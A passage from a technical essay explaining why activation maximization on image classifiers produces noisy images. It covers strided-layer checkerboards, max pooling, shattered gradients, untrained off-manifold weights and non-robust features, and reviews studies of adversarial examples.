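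Low-frequency waves also gain a high-frequency copy. Suppose a row of the incoming gradient has 112 values and contains a wave of 3 cycles. Inserting zeros doubles the row to 224 values, and it then contains both the 3-cycle wave and an equally strong wave of 109 cycles, close to the limit of 112. In general, a wave of c cycles gains a copy at 112 − c cycles, so the gradual variation expected in the gradient for a large object also appears as fine texture. The kernel weakens the copy only to the extent that it responds less to high frequencies than to low ones.

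In the forward pass, the same layer can turn high frequencies into low ones. Keeping every second value in a row of 224 makes a 109-cycle wave indistinguishable from a 3-cycle wave. This is called aliasing. The standard precaution, which follows from the Nyquist theorem, is to blur away everything above 56 cycles before halving the row. Most classifiers have no such blur, except for any blurring their learned weights happen to do.

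A fixed grid leaves a regular pattern that static lacks. In *Checkerboard-Artifact-Free Image-Enhancement Network Considering Local and Global Features*, Kinoshita and Kiya (2020) ran a plain grey image through image-enhancement networks and found a regular lattice in the spectrum of the output. If fixed grids were the only cause of the noise, activation maximization would produce a regular, repeating texture, so the irregular speckle in the bell pepper image must also have a less regular source.

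### Pooling

Max pooling is one candidate cause of the checkerboards. It divides a layer's output into small windows, typically 2 × 2, and keeps the largest value in each. A small change to the largest value changes the result by the same amount, while a small change to any other value has no effect, so the backward pass sends the whole incoming gradient to one position and zero to the other three. Average pooling keeps the mean of the window, so each of the four positions gets a quarter of the gradient.

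If the incoming gradient is 1 at every 2×2 window, average pooling turns it into a flat ¼, while max pooling turns it into one 1 and three 0s per window. The max-pooling gradient has four times the power, with a quarter of it in the same flat ¼ and three quarters in variation inside the windows. The position of each window's maximum depends on the image, so the 1s form an irregular scatter instead of a regular grid. Odena and colleagues noticed both kinds of pattern in pictures from DeepDream, a Google program that changes an image to strengthen whatever a chosen layer already responds to. They believed that max pooling caused the less organized high-frequency pattern that appeared alongside the regular checkerboards.

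Max pooling may also reinforce its own pattern. If the incoming gradient is positive, a step of gradient ascent raises the value that is already the largest, so that value is likely to be the largest at the next step and receive the entire gradient again. This holds only roughly, because the search adjusts pixels, not the pooled values.

### Many layers

A typical ImageNet classifier halves the image's width and height five times, from 224 × 224 down to 7 × 7, and each halving can add its own pattern to the gradient. A grid from the first downsampling layer repeats every 2 pixels, one from the second every 4, and one from the fifth every 32.

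The patterns also compound across layers. When a flat gradient passes back through three stride-2 convolutions whose kernels are three wide with equal weights, the last layer in the network produces 2, 1, 2, 1. The layer before it turns this into 2, 3, 1, 3, repeating every four positions, and the one before that produces 2, 5, 3, 4, 1, 4, 3, 5. The ratio of the largest value to the smallest rises from 2 to 3 to 5 in one dimension, and from 4 to 9 to 25 in an image.

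Trained weights are not all equal, and ordinary convolutions between the strided layers can smooth out a grid. Odena and colleagues found that stacked layers in image generators could in principle cancel each other's patterns but often compounded them. A generator with transposed convolutions in its last two layers produced patterns with periods of 2 and 4 pixels. Using a transposed convolution only in the last layer removed the 4-pixel pattern, and using none removed both. The patterns appeared before training, when the weights were random.

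### Where high frequencies enter a classifier's gradient

In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah and colleagues showed that backpropagating through each strided convolution or pooling layer creates checkerboard patterns in the gradient. They wrote that nobody fully understood why high-frequency patterns formed in activation maximization, but that these layers seemed to be an important part of the reason.

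In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) measured how much high-frequency power each layer adds to the gradient. They were studying attribution maps, which mark the pixels that influenced a classifier's decision on a photo and are often computed directly from the input gradient. They sent the gradient back through a ResNet50, recorded its frequency spectrum at every layer, and fitted a line to each spectrum. The flatter the line, the more power the gradient has at high frequencies.

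The slope jumped toward zero at each downsampling step and stayed about level in the layers between. An untrained ResNet50 showed nearly the same pattern, so the jumps cannot come from anything the network learned. Substituting average pooling lowered the slope markedly and removed most of the visible checkerboard. The paper concludes that max pooling is a main source of the high frequencies. For the ResNet, this is more specific than the experiment supports, because average pooling replaced the strided convolutions as well as the max-pooling layers.

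VGG16 is a cleaner comparison because it shrinks the image only by max pooling. High-frequency power again jumped at each pooling layer. The convolutions in between smoothed the gradient somewhat in the trained network, and the untrained network had slightly more high-frequency power throughout. Average pooling left less high-frequency power than the convolutions did. Muzellec and colleagues also varied the stride of the max-pooling layers. A stride of 1, which doesn't downsample, added less high-frequency power than a stride of 2, and a stride of 4 made no further difference.

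Even with average pooling, the spectra rose slightly at the highest frequencies. Some of this rise is expected, because average pooling gives all four positions in a window the same gradient. A gradient that varies from window to window therefore forms small flat tiles, and the edges between them contain high frequencies.

Muzellec and colleagues did not trace spectra layer by layer in ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, or in a vision transformer, so the evidence for these is only indirect. They removed the high frequencies from the gradient and checked whether the attribution map became more faithful, meaning that the class probability rises quickly as one reveals the top-ranked pixels and falls quickly as one deletes them. The plain gradient map's faithfulness score rose from 0.18 to 0.28 for ResNet50, from −0.01 to 0.06 for ConvNeXt, and from 0.09 to 0.10 for the transformer. They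 attribute the transformer's small gain to its lack of max pooling and striding. That is not quite accurate, because cutting an image into patches and applying the same weights to each is a convolution whose stride equals its kernel width. Each pixel is multiplied by one set of weights, as in the 2 × 2 example, so a transformer could have a grid that repeats at the width of a patch.

### Replacing the downsampling layers

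Several groups have changed a network's downsampling and then run gradient descent on pixels. Hénaff and Simoncelli did this in *Geodesics of Learned Representations* (2015), two years before *Feature Visualization*. They took two versions of a photo, such as the original and a copy shifted by 8 pixels, and searched for the sequence of images between them that formed the shortest path in VGG16's third pooling layer. These images should have shown the photo sliding across, but they had obvious artifacts, which Hénaff and Simoncelli attributed to aliasing in the 2 × 2 max pooling. They kept the convolution weights the same and replaced the max pooling with a pooling that squares the values, blurs them over 6 × 6 positions and takes the square root. Most of the artifacts vanished, and the photo moved smoothly.

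Herdt and colleagues showed in 2023 that the noise can arise without learned weights. They used two untrained ResNet34s, one with its normal strided layers and one that shrank the image by bilinear interpolation, which averages neighbouring values. In each network they recorded a real image's activations at an intermediate layer, then ran gradient descent with no prior to find an image with the same activations. The strided network produced the noisy reconstruction.

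Their work with trained networks bears on adversarial examples. They reconstructed animal photos from the activations of a ResNet50, using either plain gradient descent or a method with a pretrained image generator, which always returned something natural. They then scored the reconstructions by how closely their activations in a second network matched those of the original photos, with 1 meaning a perfect match. In a ResNet34, which shares the strided design, gradient descent scored 0.974 and the generator 0.954. In VGG19, which has max pooling instead, the generator scored higher, with 0.801 against 0.722 for gradient descent. Herdt and colleagues infer that networks with the same kind of downsampling respond to the same noise. If so, part of the transfer of adversarial examples between networks could come from shared strides rather than shared training data. The two ResNets have more than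 strides in common, though, so the comparison does not settle the question.

In generative adversarial networks, an image generator learns entirely from gradients that come back through a second network, the discriminator. When Odena and colleagues gave the discriminator a first layer with stride 2, the grid in the gradient carried over into the generator's images as a strong pattern that repeated every two pixels. With an ordinary first layer, the pattern was very mild.

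The 2024 study by Herdt and colleagues has the most careful measurements for classifiers. They tried three ways of removing the checkerboard from the gradients of ImageNet models, all of which left the first strided layer unchanged.

The simplest method changes only the backward pass, so the network's output stays the same. At each strided convolution, it averages the gradient that the layer would normally send back with three copies of that gradient, shifted one pixel to the side, one pixel down, and both. In the 2 × 2 example, every pixel would then get (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = ½. This averaging is the same as convolving with a 2 × 2 block of equal weights, so it enforces Kinoshita and Kiya's condition after the layer's gradient has been computed. The result is no longer the true gradient of anything the network computes.

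The second method shifts the input of each strided layer in the same four ways and averages the four outputs. Its gradient is smooth and correct for the modified network, but not for the original. The third replaces each strided convolution with an ordinary convolution, a bilinear reduction and another ordinary convolution. The new layers were trained to reproduce the old layers' outputs while the rest of the network stayed frozen.

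The table shows ImageNet accuracy and the reduction in the gradient's total variation, both as percentages. Total variation measures roughness by adding up the differences between neighbouring values after rescaling.

| Network | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, bilinear replacement | Accuracy, averaged forward pass | Roughness cut, bilinear | Roughness cut, averaged backward pass | Roughness cut, averaged forward pass |
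|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 73.29 | 73.12 | 53.25 | 11.1 | 18.7 | 21.5 |
| ResNet50 | 76.15 | 76.05 | 73.00 | 8.2 | 13.2 | 16.3 |
| ResNet50, adversarially trained | 57.89 | 57.86 | 56.10 | 14.1 | 18.7 | 20.7 |

With the bilinear layers, a network can lose much of its checkerboard and almost none of its accuracy, so a classifier doesn't need the checkerboard. Most of the roughness remains in every case, though some of it must be legitimate detail. Herdt and colleagues measured the roughness at hidden layers, not at the pixels, and the first layer, which they left unmodified, makes the finest checkerboard.

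The last row of the table suggests that architecture is not the main cause of the noise. The adversarially trained ResNet50 has the same strided layers as the normally trained one, and smoothing them removed at least as much roughness. Yet activation maximization on adversarially trained models produces recognizable images, so the grid, whatever it contributes, is not enough to make an image unreadable. Strided layers are also not necessary for noise, as Tanay and Griffin showed with linear classifiers.

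Networks may even perform better when trained without the checkerboard. Kinoshita and Kiya inserted a fixed averaging layer before each strided layer and trained four networks from scratch on CIFAR-10. The checkerboard disappeared from the backward pass, and test accuracy rose for all four networks, including from 81.2% to 86.2% for ResNet-18 and from 85.2% to 86.3% for ResNet-101. They attribute the improvement to the cleaner gradients. But they trained without data augmentation (such as shifted or flipped copies of the photos), so the averaging could also have helped simply by making the networks less sensitive to small shifts.

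### The checkerboard is part of the derivative

The grid is a correct part of the gradient, because aliasing lets the fine pattern change the activation. With the three-weight kernel (1, 1, 1) and stride 2, suppose every input at the centre of a kernel falls by a small amount d and the inputs on either side rise by d. Every output then rises by d − d + d = d, and later layers receive the same signal as if the whole image had become slightly brighter. At stride 1 the outputs would alternately rise and fall, and the next layer could average the change away.

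How much the search gains from the grid depends on the layer. For a strided convolution with a 3 × 3 kernel of equal weights and a flat incoming gradient, a perfectly smooth step achieves 90% of the gain of an equally long step along the gradient. With 2 × 2 max pooling, it achieves only 50%. These figures are for one layer and don't carry over directly to a deep network, but they suggest that a search can often give up a strided convolution's grid with little loss of gain, and that it loses more by giving up max pooling's scattered points.

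There is some evidence that trained classifiers depend on the favoured positions. Deletion scores measure how fast the class probability falls as one removes the pixels that a map ranks highest, and lower scores are better. Herdt and colleagues found that, averaged over their ImageNet models, the bilinear replacement made these scores 11.8% worse and the averaged forward pass made them 44.2% worse. They suggest that the original network counts some pixels more than others, so removing those few pixels is enough to destroy its prediction. Odena and colleagues had guessed that this uneven weighting might exaggerate adversarial examples, since small changes to the favoured pixels would have outsized effects, but they did not test the idea.

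Muzellec and colleagues argue the opposite, that the high frequencies are uninformative and can be treated as noise. Their argument rests on the linear approximation that also underlies gradient ascent, in which the gradient predicts how a change to the image changes the classifier's output. They removed the gradient's frequencies above a cutoff and measured how much worse the prediction became. Even with severe filtering, the error stayed close to that of the full gradient. Replacing the gradient with zeros, a shuffled copy of itself or random noise gave clearly larger errors. ConvNeXt and the transformer behaved similarly.

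The test shows that the low frequencies are enough to predict how the network responds to the tested changes ε. It can't show that the high frequencies are irrelevant, because their effect depends on the direction of ε. The approximation uses only the part of the gradient that lines up with ε. If ε is smooth, the high-frequency part of the gradient contributes nothing, however strong it is. If ε is random, the contributions mostly cancel, as they do for a linear unit.

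Activation maximization changes the input along the gradient, with a step ε = η∇f that raises the activation by about η‖∇f‖². The filtered gradient ∇_σ f predicts a rise of only η‖∇_σ f‖², which is too low by η times the power that the filter removed. So if a third of the gradient's power is at high frequencies, a third of each step's gain comes from them. High frequencies can therefore raise an activation effectively even when they don't help explain a decision about a photo.

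### Shattered gradients

Depth can make gradients irregular even without downsampling. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how the gradient changes with the input. They began with networks that take one number and return one number, with 200 rectified linear units per layer and random weights, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually as the input increased. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, and the gradient at one input was almost useless for predicting the gradient at the next.

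In a ReLU network with random weights, the gradients at two unrelated inputs become less correlated as depth increases. A typical unit is active for half of all inputs and for both of two unrelated inputs about a quarter of the time, so only half of the units that are active for the first input are also active for the second. The gradient is a sum over paths through active units, so each additional layer halves the share of paths that the two inputs have in common. After L layers the correlation between the two gradients is 1/2^L, which is less than 0.001 after 10 layers.

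Residual connections slow the decay a great deal. With them and batch normalization (rescaling each unit's values to a standard mean and spread), the correlation falls only as 1/√L. For a 100-layer network, the predicted correlation is 0.7 if each layer's contribution is scaled down to a tenth, and 0.1 if it is not. Convolutional networks of up to 50 layers behaved as predicted on CIFAR-10 photos. In the plain networks, the similarity between different photos' gradients quickly vanished with depth, but in the residual ones it was still visible at 50 layers.

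If gradients shattered during a search, successive steps would add up largely unrelated gradients, and the sum would accumulate directions that had helped at only one step. The theory gives only weak reasons to expect this in activation maximization. It applies to untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect. Its formula is also for pairs of unrelated inputs, whereas successive images in a search are nearly identical and share most of their active units.

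Shattering also describes how gradients differ between images, not how neighbouring pixels differ within one gradient. A network's gradient could change completely from one image to the next and still be smooth at each. If shattering were the main cause of the noise, smaller steps would help, because they keep each image close to the one before it. But Olah and colleagues still got noise from GoogLeNet after carefully tuning the step size, so at least some of the noise must already be in the gradient at a single image.

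## Directions in image space that natural images do not use

Strides and pooling can explain a regular texture in the gradient, but the bell pepper image is mostly irregular speckle. Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers produced speckle when overfitting tilted their weights toward patterns that the data hardly contain. A network can end up with such weights without overfitting, because it starts with random weights and training corrects only those that affect its output on the training images.

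### Weights that training never changes

Take a linear unit, a(x) = w · x, and an error L that depends on the image only through a. For a training image x, the derivative of the error with respect to one weight is

∂L/∂w_i = L′(a) · x_i

If x_i is zero in every training image, the derivative of the loss with respect to w_i is always zero, so w_i keeps its random starting value. Images of handwritten digits come close to this case because their corner pixels are nearly always black.

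A leftover weight has no effect on the unit's output for images like the training images, because w_i x_i is zero for all of them. But the input gradient of a linear unit is w itself, so it includes the leftover weights at full size. From its first step, activation maximization therefore changes pixels that are black in every training image.

A CIFAR-10 photo has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Suppose the training images use only 20 of them, the 20 learned weights form a vector of length 1, and the starting weights are random with a standard deviation of 0.05. The other 3,052 weights never change, and their squared length is about

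3,052 × 0.05² = 7.63

The squared length of the whole gradient is then 8.63, and 7.63/8.63, or about 88%, of it points off the data manifold. Since a step along the gradient raises a linear unit's activation by η‖w‖², 88% of the gain comes from pixel changes that carry no information about the class. The share depends on the size of the starting weights. With the usual variance of 1/3,072 (a standard deviation of 0.018), it is about half.

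The argument also works for patterns that cover the whole image, as they do in photos. The gradient of the error with respect to the weights w is L′(a) x, a multiple of the training image x, so each training step only adds multiples of training images to w. If every training image is a weighted sum of the same 20 patterns, w can change only along those patterns, and the part of w at right angles to them keeps its starting value. Gaussian starting weights have the same spread in every direction, so the 88% figure still holds.

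Seen as an image, this leftover part is static with 20 patterns removed. Summing over many pixels explains why a faint pattern can produce a strong response, but not why the pattern is fine-grained. The fine grain comes from the leftover weights, which began as static that nothing in training smoothed.

Photos vary at least slightly in almost every direction, so few weights stay exactly where they started. But training moves a weight slowly when the data vary little along its direction. For a linear unit with a squared error, one step of gradient descent removes a fraction ησ² of the weight's error, where η is the training step size and σ² is the variance of the data along that direction. In photos, a 112-cycle wave has about 1/12,500 of the power of a one-cycle wave. If the step size is just large enough to correct the one-cycle wave's weight in one step, halving the error in the 112-cycle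 wave's weight takes about 8,700 steps. Training methods that adjust the step size separately for each weight narrow this gap.

### Networks with a hidden layer

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved a version of this result for networks with one hidden layer of m rectified linear units:

N(x) = Σ_i u_i max(0, w_i · x)

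Training changes only the vectors w_i and leaves each u_i fixed at +1/√m or −1/√m. The entries of w_i start with variance 1/d, where d is the number of inputs. The training images lie in a subspace, with ℓ of the d dimensions orthogonal to it. As in the linear case, every update to w_i is a multiple of a training image, so the component of w_i orthogonal to the subspace never changes.

At an image x₀ in the subspace, the input gradient is the sum of u_i w_i over the k hidden units that are active there. Outside the subspace this is a sum of k random vectors, with a typical squared length of kℓ/(md). Melamed and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), the length of this part is at least

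√(kℓ / (2md))

The bound does not depend on the labels, the number of training images or the length of training. With 3,072 inputs, 3,052 unused dimensions and half of the hidden units active, it is about 0.5 for any hidden layer width.

A large gradient does not guarantee that a small change will flip the label, because hidden units can switch on or off along the way. A second theorem uses a single direction, built from the leftover weights of all the hidden units. Moving far enough along it flips the label of any image in the subspace, though the distance required depends on the image. This direction is also random static. However, the theorem requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²d), which allows at most eight hidden units for 3,072 inputs and 20 used dimensions. The authors regard this as a limitation of their proof technique.

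Smaller starting weights and weight decay both shrink the leftover weights. If the starting weights have standard deviation β, the gradient outside the subspace has a length of at most β√(2kℓ/m), so this bound falls in proportion to β. Weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, multiplies each leftover weight by (1 − ηλ) at every step, where λ is the strength of the penalty, and the training images produce no gradient to oppose it. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, 37% of the starting value remains after 100,000 steps.

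Melamed and colleagues tested the first remedy on a three-layer network, using MNIST digits projected onto a 32-dimensional subspace. They trained the network with the first layer's starting weights divided by increasingly large factors, then measured how far an attack had to move 200 images to change their labels. Smaller starting weights increased this distance for attacks outside the subspace and for unrestricted attacks, but made almost no difference for attacks within the subspace, which is consistent with the theory.

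Real datasets only roughly fit the assumption of a flat subspace. In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 principal directions hold 95% of the variance, but the images still vary a little along the others. The theory also does not cover convolutions. A first-layer kernel covering 7 × 7 positions and three colours has only 147 weights, and patches of photos vary along all 147 directions, though only slightly along some. Training therefore changes all of these weights, so only the weaker argument about slow learning applies. Melamed and colleagues leave deeper networks, convolutions and curved manifolds as open questions.

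### Where attacks on trained networks point

Convolutional networks respond strongly to changes that move an image off the manifold. For *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) built a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly. They took the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them. Six numbers describe these transformations, so for a given letter and font the manifold has six dimensions within the 784-dimensional space of 28 × 28 images.

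In one study, researchers attacked trained classifiers with an L∞ budget of 0.3, then found the point on the data manifold closest to each adversarial image. That point was almost always the original image, so the attack had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. A cruder test on handwritten characters, which approximated the manifold from each image's 50 nearest neighbours, gave the same result.

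A random direction would give almost the same angle, because in 784 dimensions it has on average 778/784, or more than 99%, of its squared length outside a six-dimensional manifold. The result therefore shows that attacks do not tend to follow the manifold, but not that these networks are more sensitive off it than along it.

Stutz and colleagues also found adversarial examples on the manifold by changing the six transformation numbers instead of the pixels. The manifold of a real dataset is unknown, so they trained an image generator on each class and adjusted its internal settings to fool the classifier. These examples were significantly harder to find, and they look like meaningful edits, such as a handwritten 8 losing its tail or a pullover losing its collar.

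As the training set grew from 250 to 40,000 images, test error fell and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, which is why Stutz and colleagues describe on-manifold adversarial examples as generalization errors. The success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed. The linear case predicts this pattern, because additional training images from the same manifold give no information about the directions that lead off it.

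Unused directions therefore cannot explain every adversarial example, but they remain a plausible explanation for the static, since the on-manifold examples did not look like static.

### How much of image space a class takes up

An adversarial attack starts near a photo, while activation maximization usually starts in noise, far from any training image. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) studies a network's perceptual manifold for a class, which is the region of image space that the network confidently assigns to that class. For CIFAR-10, this region contains every image that the network assigns to the class with a probability above 0.9.

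The study sampled the region by running activation maximization on the class log-probability without a prior. Each search started from uniform random pixels and stopped once the probability passed 0.9. The study collected up to a million samples and used two methods to estimate the region's dimension.

The first estimate, the participation ratio, uses the variances λ_1, λ_2, … of the samples along their principal directions:

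d_PR = (Σ_j λ_j)² / Σ_j λ_j²

If the samples vary equally along 20 directions and not at all along the rest, the first estimate gives 20. The second estimate compares each sample's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to its second-nearest. On a manifold of dimension d, the ratio of the second distance to the first exceeds μ for a fraction μ^(−d) of the samples, so the two distances are nearly equal when d is large. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with d, so this estimate is only a lower bound for high-dimensional regions.

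| Network and input | Values per image | Participation ratio, confident region | Nearest-neighbour estimate, confident region | Participation ratio, photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 | about 10 |
| CLIP, 32 × 32 input | 3,072 | about 2,650 | at least 412 | about 10 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | not estimated | about 20 |
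| CLIP, full-size input | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 | about 20 |

For ImageNet, Salvatore and colleagues lowered the confidence threshold to 0.8. CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions, scores the similarity between an image and a text instead of giving class probabilities. Photos typically score about 0.3 against a vague caption such as "an image of a cat", and white noise scores about 0.25. The team required a score of 0.6, and their search still reached it from noise.

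They also gave CLIP the nonsense caption "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". The dimension of its region was statistically indistinguishable from that for "a photo of a bedroom", and the samples for both captions look like noise. Evidently, an image can be changed to score very high for a caption even when the caption names nothing visible.

To connect dimension with adversarial examples, Salvatore and colleagues model the region as a d-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre in a space of D dimensions. Each coordinate of a uniformly random image has variance 1/12, and so does each coordinate of the centre, so their difference has variance 1/6 per coordinate. The D − d directions outside the ellipsoid's subspace contribute all of their variance to the squared distance. Within the subspace, only the part beyond the ellipsoid's edge counts. The expected squared distance is approximately

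(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. As d rises toward D, the first term falls to zero. In their simulation with D = 3,072, the squared distance fell from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. Two random images are 512 apart on the same measure.

The model explains the trend better than it explains the size of real attacks. In the networks, the squared distance between the starting noise and the confident image fell toward zero as the dimension approached 3,072. But an L∞ budget of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image allows a squared distance of at most about 3, far less than 50.

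### Eighteen networks

If the size of the region causes adversarial examples, networks that resist attacks should have smaller regions. Salvatore and colleagues measured 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking of networks by their accuracy under attack. Robust accuracy is the share of test photos that a network still classifies correctly under a strong set of attacks, and it ranged from 0% to more than 70% across the classifiers. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower participation ratios, down to about 250 for the most robust. The ratio for photos is about 10, so even these networks assign classes to a far wider range of images than people would.

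The squared distance from the starting noise rose to about 600 for the lowest-dimensional regions. Networks trained on ImageNet showed the same two trends.

Samples from most of these regions look like noise. The exceptions come from the most robust networks, and only from the classes with the lowest dimensions, as the four networks that the paper illustrates in most detail show:

| Robust accuracy | Participation ratio | Classes with recognizable samples |
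|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 3,060 | none |
| 43.21% | from 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | none |
| 60.04% | 289 for horse, 307 for dog | horse, dog |
| 71.07% | 80 for deer, 133 for dog, 140 for horse | deer, dog, horse |

The second row shows that a network can resist many attacks and still produce unreadable images. On ImageNet, samples from the more robust networks contained distinct textures and parts of objects rather than whole objects.

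### What the dimension estimate measures

Strictly speaking, the confident region of a network always has the full dimension of image space. The class probability changes continuously with the pixels, so any image with a probability above 0.9 is surrounded by a small ball of images that are also above 0.9, and that ball extends in all 3,072 directions. This holds however robust the network is. The participation ratio instead measures how widely the samples spread, which depends on how the search produces them.

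In a standard network, the samples barely move from the uniform noise where they start, so their spread should be close to that of the noise. A million images of uniform noise alone would give a participation ratio of D/(1 + D/1,000,000), which is about 3,063 for CIFAR-10 images and about 130,800 for ImageNet images. The reported values are nearly the same, at 3,060 and "over 130,000".

Two other measurements in the paper fit this interpretation. The samples from standard networks have a flat frequency spectrum, like white noise, and their variances cluster around 0.1, compared with 0.083 in every direction for uniform noise.

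The near-zero distance is therefore the stronger finding, since it means that almost any noise image lies a tiny step from a confident example of any class. The dimension of 3,060 mostly reflects the fact that the starting images were noise. The experiment also cannot show whether the gradient adds noise, because the search stops before it has changed the image much. The searches on CLIP encoders are better evidence on that point, because they started from near-uniform grey and travelled much further.

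*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022) describes an earlier method that uses random flat slices of image space instead of the spread of samples. It finds how many dimensions a slice needs before it meets the confident region. If the region is flat, its dimension and the slice's must add up to at least D, the dimension of image space, for the two to meet. This estimate also depends on the starting point, since each slice passes through one, and in practice the method averages over many.

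The low dimension values for robust networks cannot be a product of the starting noise, because the search had to replace most of that noise to reach the region. However, some of the link between dimension and robustness may be built into the method, because the search has to travel further when a network resists small changes, and its samples then retain less of the starting noise. The link is not purely a matter of definition, since RobustBench measures resistance around photos and the search starts from noise. Salvatore and colleagues checked the connection for the "truck" class by also starting the search from photos of other classes. Across networks, the distances from photos were strongly correlated with the distances from noise and slightly smaller.

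### The route through the network

An image far from the manifold could still activate the same internal features as a photo. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested this on Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet) in *Don't trust your eyes*. They optimized ten images for each of ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes and compared the images' activations at each layer with those of photos from the same class. They measured similarity as the rank correlation between two images' activations, rescaled so that 1 is the typical similarity between two photos of the same class and 0 is the typical similarity between photos of different classes.

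Through the first two thirds of the layers, the optimized images had similarity scores close to 0 when compared with photos of the same class. An image optimized for "cat" was about as similar to a photo of a cat as a photo of a pizza would be. Similarity rose only in the last third. The optimized images therefore activated the class output while largely bypassing the intermediate features that photos activate.

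Geirhos and colleagues made these images with the standard random transformations and image parameterization of Lucent, a feature visualization library. Both act as priors, so the images did not come from plain activation maximization. Unconstrained images look even less like photos and would probably do no better on this test, but the experiment did not include them.

Even with priors, the optimized images remain easy to tell from photos. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small six-layer network to separate ImageNet photos from images taken at various steps of the optimization, and it classified 99.49% of new examples correctly.

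They then showed that two networks can agree on every photo and still give completely different results under activation maximization. In one layer of a ResNet-50, they gave each of the 512 units an extra filter with a bias so negative that it stays silent on photos. Activation maximization drives units much harder than photos do, which switches the extra filters on. The optimized images for all 512 units became nearly identical, while the network's accuracy on ImageNet did not change. Because the filters were added deliberately, the experiment does not show that training produces them.

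*Feature Accentuation* (2024) repeats the layer-by-layer comparison with searches that start from a photo. Conventional optimized images again had low similarity to photos of their class. When the search penalized moving the activations at an early layer away from the photo's, the resulting images were as similar to photos of their class as those photos are to one another, and on average more similar. Without the penalty, the images' activations drifted away from natural ones toward those of conventional optimized images, even though the search still started from a photo and used priors.

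## Whether the noise carries information the network learned

The noise may come from random starting weights and strided layers, in which case it has nothing to do with how the network recognizes a pepper in a photo. Or it may contain patterns that the network relies on in photos but people can't see.

If the noise is an accident, a prior that removes it gives a better picture of what the unit detects, but if the network uses those patterns, the prior deletes part of what the researcher wanted to find out. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that priors do delete patterns the network uses, and that an explanation of a standard network cannot both make sense to people and be faithful to the network.

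### Useful patterns that are easy to flip

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f(x) that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one over the dataset. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if its sign tends to match the label:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

where E is the average over the data. The feature is robustly useful if the match survives the worst change an attacker can make within the budget:

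E[min y · f(x + δ)] > 0, with the minimum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A non-robust feature helps predict the label on unmodified images, but a small adversarial perturbation can make it misleading. Ordinary training rewards a classifier only for predicting labels, so it does not favour robust features over non-robust ones.

For two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ, the most accurate classifier is linear, with weights Σ⁻¹μ. If the directions vary independently, direction i gets the weight μ_i/σ_i², so a direction along which the classes differ only slightly can still get a large weight if the images vary very little along it.

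Suppose the images vary along only two patterns. A smooth pattern has an average strength of +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. A faint, static-like pattern has averages of +0.1 and −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The smooth pattern gets a weight of 1 and the faint one gets 0.1/0.05² = 40. A classifier would be right 84% of the time using the smooth pattern alone, 98% using the faint pattern alone, and about 99% using both.

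So the classifier gains a lot of accuracy from the faint pattern. But that pattern accounts for more than 99.9% of the squared length of the classifier's gradient, and activation maximization from grey would draw almost nothing else. Changing the faint pattern by 0.125 flips the classifier's label for an average image, although the two class averages are 2 apart. The boundary is tilted like Tanay and Griffin's, but without overfitting, because the low-variance direction here carries most of the information about the label, while theirs carried none.

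### Training on photos with the wrong labels

To find out whether real photos contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way. For each training photo, they picked a target class and altered the photo with an adversarial attack until the network assigned it to that class. They limited each alteration to an L2 norm of 0.5, which allows a typical change of a little over two brightness levels per value. They then labeled each altered photo with its target class, trained a new network from scratch on these photos, and tested it on ordinary test photos with their true labels.

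To a person, the new training set looks mislabeled, with dogs called cats and ships called frogs. The target label was random in one version and determined by the true class in the other, so that every dog, for example, was labeled "horse". A network that learned from the visible content of the second version would call dogs in the test set horses and get nearly everything wrong.

They repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts some ImageNet classes into nine broad groups such as dog, bird and insect. The table shows accuracy on ordinary test photos.

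| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photos and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photos, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photos, fixed target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%. Only the perturbations in the fixed-target set linked a photo to the right answer, so they must have contained patterns that predict the class of new photos. Overfitting cannot explain this result, because quirks of the first network's training set would not help a second network classify photos neither had seen.

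Several researchers replied in the online journal *Distill*. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that an attack can also add a faint amount of a visible feature. With random targets, the visible content is initially unrelated to the label, so even a slight addition creates a correlation that a new network can learn. He estimated that this leakage explains at least 23.5 of the 88 points of accuracy on a random-target set. It can't explain the fixed-target result, because the visible content there is strongly associated with the wrong class.

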